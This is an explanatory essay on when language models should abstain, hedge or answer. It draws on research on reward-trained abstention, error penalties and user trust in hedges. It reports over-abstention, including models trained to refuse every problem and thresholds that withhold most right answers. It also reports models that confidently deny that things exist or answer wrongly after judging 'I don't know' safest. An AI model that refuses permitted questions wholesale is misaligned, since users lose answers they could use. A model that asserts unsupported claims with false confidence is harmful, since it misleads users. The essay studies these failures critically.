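Some of these figures are estimates from published percentages, and the AIME row assumes that the boldest version never abstained. On answerable questions, Trust-Align did no better than random abstention, so its benefit came entirely from unanswerable ones. For each error they avoided, HALT and Abstain-R1 lost about half as many right answers as random abstention would. The two methods that penalise errors directly did better still, but they were tested on puzzles and mathematics, where the model has the most evidence about whether it is likely to succeed, so the comparison doesn't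 show that they would be the best methods for factual questions.

### Models without special training

Most models without this kind of training make the opposite mistake and answer too often. When the models in the Minecraft test had to rely on memory, they attempted 91 percent of the answerable questions on average but scored only 24 percent, and they abstained on just 17 percent of the unanswerable ones. Giving them five passages to read raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 56 percent and the attempt rate on answerable ones to 97 percent.

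When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, they abstained on 46 percent of unanswerable questions, down from 56 percent, while their accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. One model first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a page about the Magma Cube and wrongly identified the two as the same creature.

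Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining on the unanswerable questions. These results depend partly on what counts as abstaining. For example, when asked about copper horse armour, one model replied that no such item existed, which it had no way of knowing. Thakur and colleagues don't count such replies as abstentions, because the model hasn't admitted that it lacks information. When they do count them, the result for newer models changes.

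Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. Thirteen of the models had an optional extended reasoning stage. When they relied on memory, turning this stage on lowered their rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions became unsupported claims that something didn't exist, and the rest became attempted answers. *AbstentionBench* had already found a similar problem in 2025. Mohamadi and colleagues report that reasoning models in that study did 24 percent worse at abstaining than the models they were based on.

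Telling a model about a penalty often has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and gain 1 for a right one. On 1,273 questions from medical exams, no model abstained, although they got between 6 and 36 percent wrong. On school mathematics problems they almost never abstained. In one case, a DeepSeek model reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer anyway.

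Some models responded more to stated penalties on very difficult science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 percent with no stated penalty to 21 percent with a penalty of 100. In Zong and colleagues' test of little-known facts, a simple instruction to admit uncertainty had a much larger effect on GPT-5 mini. Models may respond to such instructions mainly when a question seems hard, regardless of the penalty for a mistake.

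Some newer models, like Claude Mythos 5.1, are less cautious than their predecessors. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 3 Flash abstained on only 4 percent of the unanswerable questions when it relied on memory, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, abstained on 45 percent. The older model was also the most cautious of the ordinary models when it had passages to read, and it skipped about a fifth of the answerable questions. When asked which animal scares away cave spiders, for example, it replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, although the first passage mentioned armadillos.

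### When a model abstains on everything

Models abstain on almost every question in only a few special cases. In one, Llama-3-8B, with no further training, answered almost nothing when Zong and colleagues told it to admit uncertainty. The other cases come from reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining or penalises errors heavily.

With an error penalty of 10, the model in the logic-puzzle experiment at one stage abstained on about 90 percent of all puzzles, then settled at around 40 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues write that a penalty of 20 led to "universal abstention", but they also describe training curves in which the share of right answers is 40 percent or more for every penalty. These claims can't both be true of the finished model, so the experiment is weak evidence that a high penalty makes a model abstain on everything.

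Arora and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a standard form of reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for solving a problem and 0.4 points for abstaining. The model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 problems but can't yet tell which ones. It earns 20 points if it attempts them all and 40 if it abstains on them all. It would earn 52 by solving the 20 and abstaining on the other 80, but it must first learn to tell them apart. Until then, abstaining on everything is the better strategy. Once the model adopts that strategy, it makes hardly any attempts and so has almost no successes to learn from.

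The reward for abstaining has to suit the model's ability. In a simple maze task, a small neural network could either try to reach a goal or go to a safe square nearby, the equivalent of abstaining. It initially reached the goal about 20 percent of the time. When the safe square was worth 0.1 points, the network stopped going there, and when it was worth 0.3 or more, the network soon went only there. At 0.2, the network still sometimes tried to reach the goal, but it stopped improving.

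GracefulRL avoids this trap by changing what the training maximises. If c is the reward for abstaining, the standard method maximises the model's average score:

chance of success + c × chance of abstaining

GracefulRL instead maximises:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, a model that almost never succeeds has a very low value on the first term, and even a small increase in its chance of success raises that value a lot. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to attempt problems even when it is abstaining on nearly all of them. With the same reward of 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21 percent of the training problems and abstained on 58 percent. Its abstention under the standard method was therefore a failure of training and didn't show that it couldn't learn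 which problems to attempt.

In one experiment, rewarding caution even led to more successes. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Without a reward for stopping safely, the model completed 67 percent of games and hit a mine in 17 percent. Trained with GracefulRL and a reward of 0.5 for stopping safely, it completed 77 percent and hit a mine in 6 percent. With the same reward but the standard training method, it never hit a mine, but it also never completed a game.

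## When fewer errors are worth more silence

Developers who reward a model for abstaining must decide how much an abstention is worth compared with an error. For users, this depends on how much harm a false answer does.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. L is the error penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average:

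p − (1 − p) × L

The model should answer only if this is more than zero, which is the case when:

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90 percent, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 99 percent. For any finite penalty, the threshold stays below 100 percent. A norm that allows only answers that are 100 percent likely to be right therefore treats errors as infinitely bad, so no number of right answers could make up for a small risk of one mistake.

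Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. But with a penalty of 1 point, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0.

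### When another check pays

The same rule shows how many independent checks are worthwhile for the invented model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The first check removes 210 errors and withholds 70 right answers, so it is worthwhile if 210 × L is more than 70, that is, if L is above 1/3.

| Check | Errors removed | Right answers withheld | Pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 210 | 70 | 1/3 |
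| Second | 63 | 63 | 1 |
| Third | about 19 | about 57 | 3 |
| Fourth | about 6 | about 51 | 9 |

The error penalty needed to justify another check triples with each check. A tenth check would be justified only if the penalty were more than 6,561 times the reward for a right answer, and no finite penalty could justify an endless series of checks.

Moderate strictness can be very valuable, though. With a penalty of 9, the model scores −2,000 points without any checks, −180 with one, 324 with two and 437 with three. But if the checks share all their errors, checks after the first change nothing. Only 87.5 percent of the answers the model gives are then right, so it should abstain on everything if the penalty is above 7.

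Answering almost nothing can also be the best policy for a well-calibrated model. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a 90 percent threshold leaves about 84 right answers and 7 wrong ones out of 1,000. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the model scores only about 20 points, but answering everything would score −1,500. The model over-abstains severely, withholding 666 right answers, but with this penalty it has no better option unless it can hedge or look things up.

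### What an error costs

The penalty depends on who is asking and why. Someone trying to remember the title of a film will probably recognise it, so a wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds and the penalty may be below 1/3. The right time from Ana might save the stranger at the bus stop ten minutes of looking for a timetable, while a wrong time might mean a ninety-minute walk home, which makes the penalty 9. If missing the bus meant missing an operation, the penalty could be in the hundreds. It could be as high for a question about the maximum dose of a medicine. These are rough guesses, but the same question can have very different penalties, and a model often can't determine which one applies.

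Under this rule, higher stakes require a higher probability of being right, not more levels of knowledge.

Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a complaint for damages. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer.

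Whether the person can afford a lawyer matters because it affects what they will do if the friend says nothing. The simple rule gives silence a value of zero, but people who get no answer may ask someone else. Suppose they would then rely on another source that has a probability q of being right. Abstaining is now worth q − (1 − q) × L, and answering is better by:

(p − q) × (1 + L)

This is positive whenever p is greater than q, so the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than the other source, whatever the penalty. A model that is 60 percent likely to be right about a medicine should send the user to a pharmacist, who is more likely to be right. But if the user would otherwise trust a forum that is right half the time, abstaining makes things worse. It is unclear how often people turn to worse sources after a chatbot abstains, so this harm is hard to estimate.

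Errors also do less harm if users notice them before acting, but people can be bad at this. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a human tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what it does. Only 36 percent of the AI's moves were correct. People who read its ordinary messages accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves and 79 percent of the right ones, so they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. They had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong move, and might be more careful with a medical question. But a user who can't check the answer can't reduce the harm from an error.

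Users may also repeat what a model tells them. Repetition alone doesn't raise the penalty for errors, because people repeat right answers too, but it does if a false belief is hard to correct later. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, which start from evidence that people can acquire an AI system's biases. If they do, an error can affect decisions they later make without the system.

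### Stating the penalty

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. In the 2025 preprint behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests. Nine marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this marking, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right scores better on average than abstaining. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 would make abstaining better.

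Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question's instructions, to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, since a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule in reverse, so a threshold of 75 percent means a penalty of 3 points (the preprint prints 2 by mistake). Some human exams already do something similar, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams, and the American SAT used to.

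If a test states its penalty for errors, one model could be best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no imperfect model will be best for every penalty. Researchers can check whether a model adjusts well by comparing its right and wrong answers under different stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state their penalties, because separate tests of honesty have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing. They accept that these penalties would be somewhat arbitrary, since the real harm from an error varies too much between users.

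Stating a penalty for wrong answers may not make models abstain more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on school mathematics and on very difficult expert questions. The ten models they list, which include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly abstained more as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

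Wang and colleagues then applied the L/(1 + L) rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. The stated confidence was therefore useful, even though the models had not used it to decide when to abstain. But every score was still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A developer who applies the rule to a model's stated confidence still needs to correct for overconfidence.

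Zong and colleagues got a larger response with a prompt in which they asked for the model's confidence, announced the payoffs, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. With these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70 percent likely to be right.

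On little-known facts, GPT-5 mini then withheld 64 percent of the answers it would have got wrong and 19 percent of those it would have got right. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty had made it withhold more of both, including over half of the right answers. Removing any part of the new prompt made its abstentions less well targeted:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong |
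|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without asking for confidence | 25% | 26% |

The full prompt balances errors and silence better than the plain instruction, but the model wasn't really following the payoffs. It should have answered only when it had at least a 70 percent chance of being right, yet only about 64 percent of its answers were right. Under the announced scoring, it scored about 0.34 points per question, while always abstaining would have scored 0.4. The plain instruction would have scored about 0.45, even though it led the model to withhold right answers.

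Announcing payoffs can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't reliably set the threshold that a user needs. When Zong and colleagues left out the principles and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the confidence threshold for answering should have risen above 99 percent, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42 percent. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5 percent, but a model that followed the scoring would have stopped answering, since a right answer still earned only 1 point. Training with a penalty, as in Reinforced Hesitation, gives developers more control.

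### When to insist on silence

A strict threshold makes the most sense when an error could do serious harm, the user can't check the answer, and a better source is available. A patient who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a medicine may be in this position. If the penalty is 99 and a pharmacist can answer the question in a few minutes, a model that is 95 percent likely to be right should abstain.

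This argument is stronger when the model is overconfident. Suppose a model reports 99 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, but only 95 are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 99, the model scores 95 − 5 × 99 = −400 points. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the model's confidence is on such questions has good reason to require a wide safety margin, or to have the model abstain on the whole topic.

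Hedging may not offer enough protection in such cases. In one version of the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues, who knew the correct moves, added expressions of doubt to some of the wrong ones. People then accepted 34 percent of those moves, down from 59 percent. That rate would still be far too high if the error were a dose that could kill someone.

But most questions are less risky than one about a medicine dose. A threshold strict enough for doses would make a model useless to someone trying to remember a film title, and would withhold a good guess from a person who has nobody else to ask. Even when the question is serious, a doubtful answer can tell the user what to look up. High stakes are a reason to require more certainty for particular answers, but not for everything a model says.

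### Expressing doubt instead

Yona and colleagues propose that models should express doubt faithfully instead of abstaining, which means matching the confidence of their wording to their internal confidence in each answer. A model should sound sure if it would give the same answer when asked again, and unsure if it might give a conflicting one. They compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

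A hedge adds a third option to the rule. Suppose the penalty for a wrong flat answer is 9. A hedge makes users check the answer, so a right hedged answer is worth only 0.7 points, but a wrong one costs only 1. For 100 answers that are each 80 percent likely to be right, the three options score:

- flat answers: 80 − 20 × 9 = −100
- abstaining: 0
- hedged answers: 80 × 0.7 − 20 × 1 = 36

With these invented values, the model should abstain when its confidence is below about 59 percent, hedge between 59 and 96 percent, and answer without a hedge above that. If it couldn't hedge, it would have to abstain below 90 percent. The option to hedge is the best argument against strict abstention, because hedged answers keep most of the value of right answers and protect users from wrong ones better than unhedged answers do.

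The argument depends on users taking the hedge seriously. If they ignore it, a hedged answer is as risky as an unhedged one, and the 100 hedged answers also score −100. Users are more likely to ignore hedges that appear on every answer, and such hedges don't show them what to check.

Most studies of computer security warnings have found that people dismiss them more often than they should, according to the review in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026). Some attribute this to habituation, meaning that people respond less to a warning they see often. Evidence on standard warnings about AI is mixed. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived scientific texts written by AI. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared, and some participants took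 disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but the study had only 52 participants. But the medical experiments found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to acquire the AI's biases, so general warnings can sometimes help.

The puzzle experiment provides better evidence about hedges on individual answers. In three versions, the AI's message described the piece it had placed:

| Version | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
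|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 57% | 79% |
| Hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

The hedges in the last version were hardly better than random. The AI's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, and 69 percent of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64 percent of all moves. People were clearly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than when the hedges marked real errors. They also accepted fewer right moves than when there were no hedges, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment shows that badly placed hedges don't provide the benefit of well-placed ones, and suggests they may also do harm.

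Without special prompting, models rarely hedge, and their hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded how they worded their answers. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

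They also removed essential information from each question, for example by asking "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming the chief. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When the models answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, but they hedged these errors about as rarely as they hedged errors on complete questions.

Yona and colleagues agree that current models are bad at expressing doubt, but think this is easier to fix than models' inability to separate truth from error. A faithful hedge only has to match the model's internal state, so the model doesn't need to know whether that state matches the truth. Training models to hedge faithfully is still difficult. If developers teach a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it later learns, the hedge becomes false. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure,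 without using its own uncertainty.

Even perfectly faithful hedging wouldn't flag the errors a model is confident in. If a model would give the same wrong founding date every time, a faithful answer states that date without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that giving models more knowledge is the only way to remove them. These errors may harm users the most, because nothing in the wording suggests a need to check. Abstention based on the model's own confidence would miss them too.

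A model that can search the web may not need to choose between hedging and abstaining, because it can look the answer up. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes awareness of uncertainty more important, since the model has to decide when to search and what to do if a source contradicts it. A model with high confidence in a wrong date, for example, may never check it. When errors on some kind of question would be serious enough, a developer can require the model to search every time, however confident it is.
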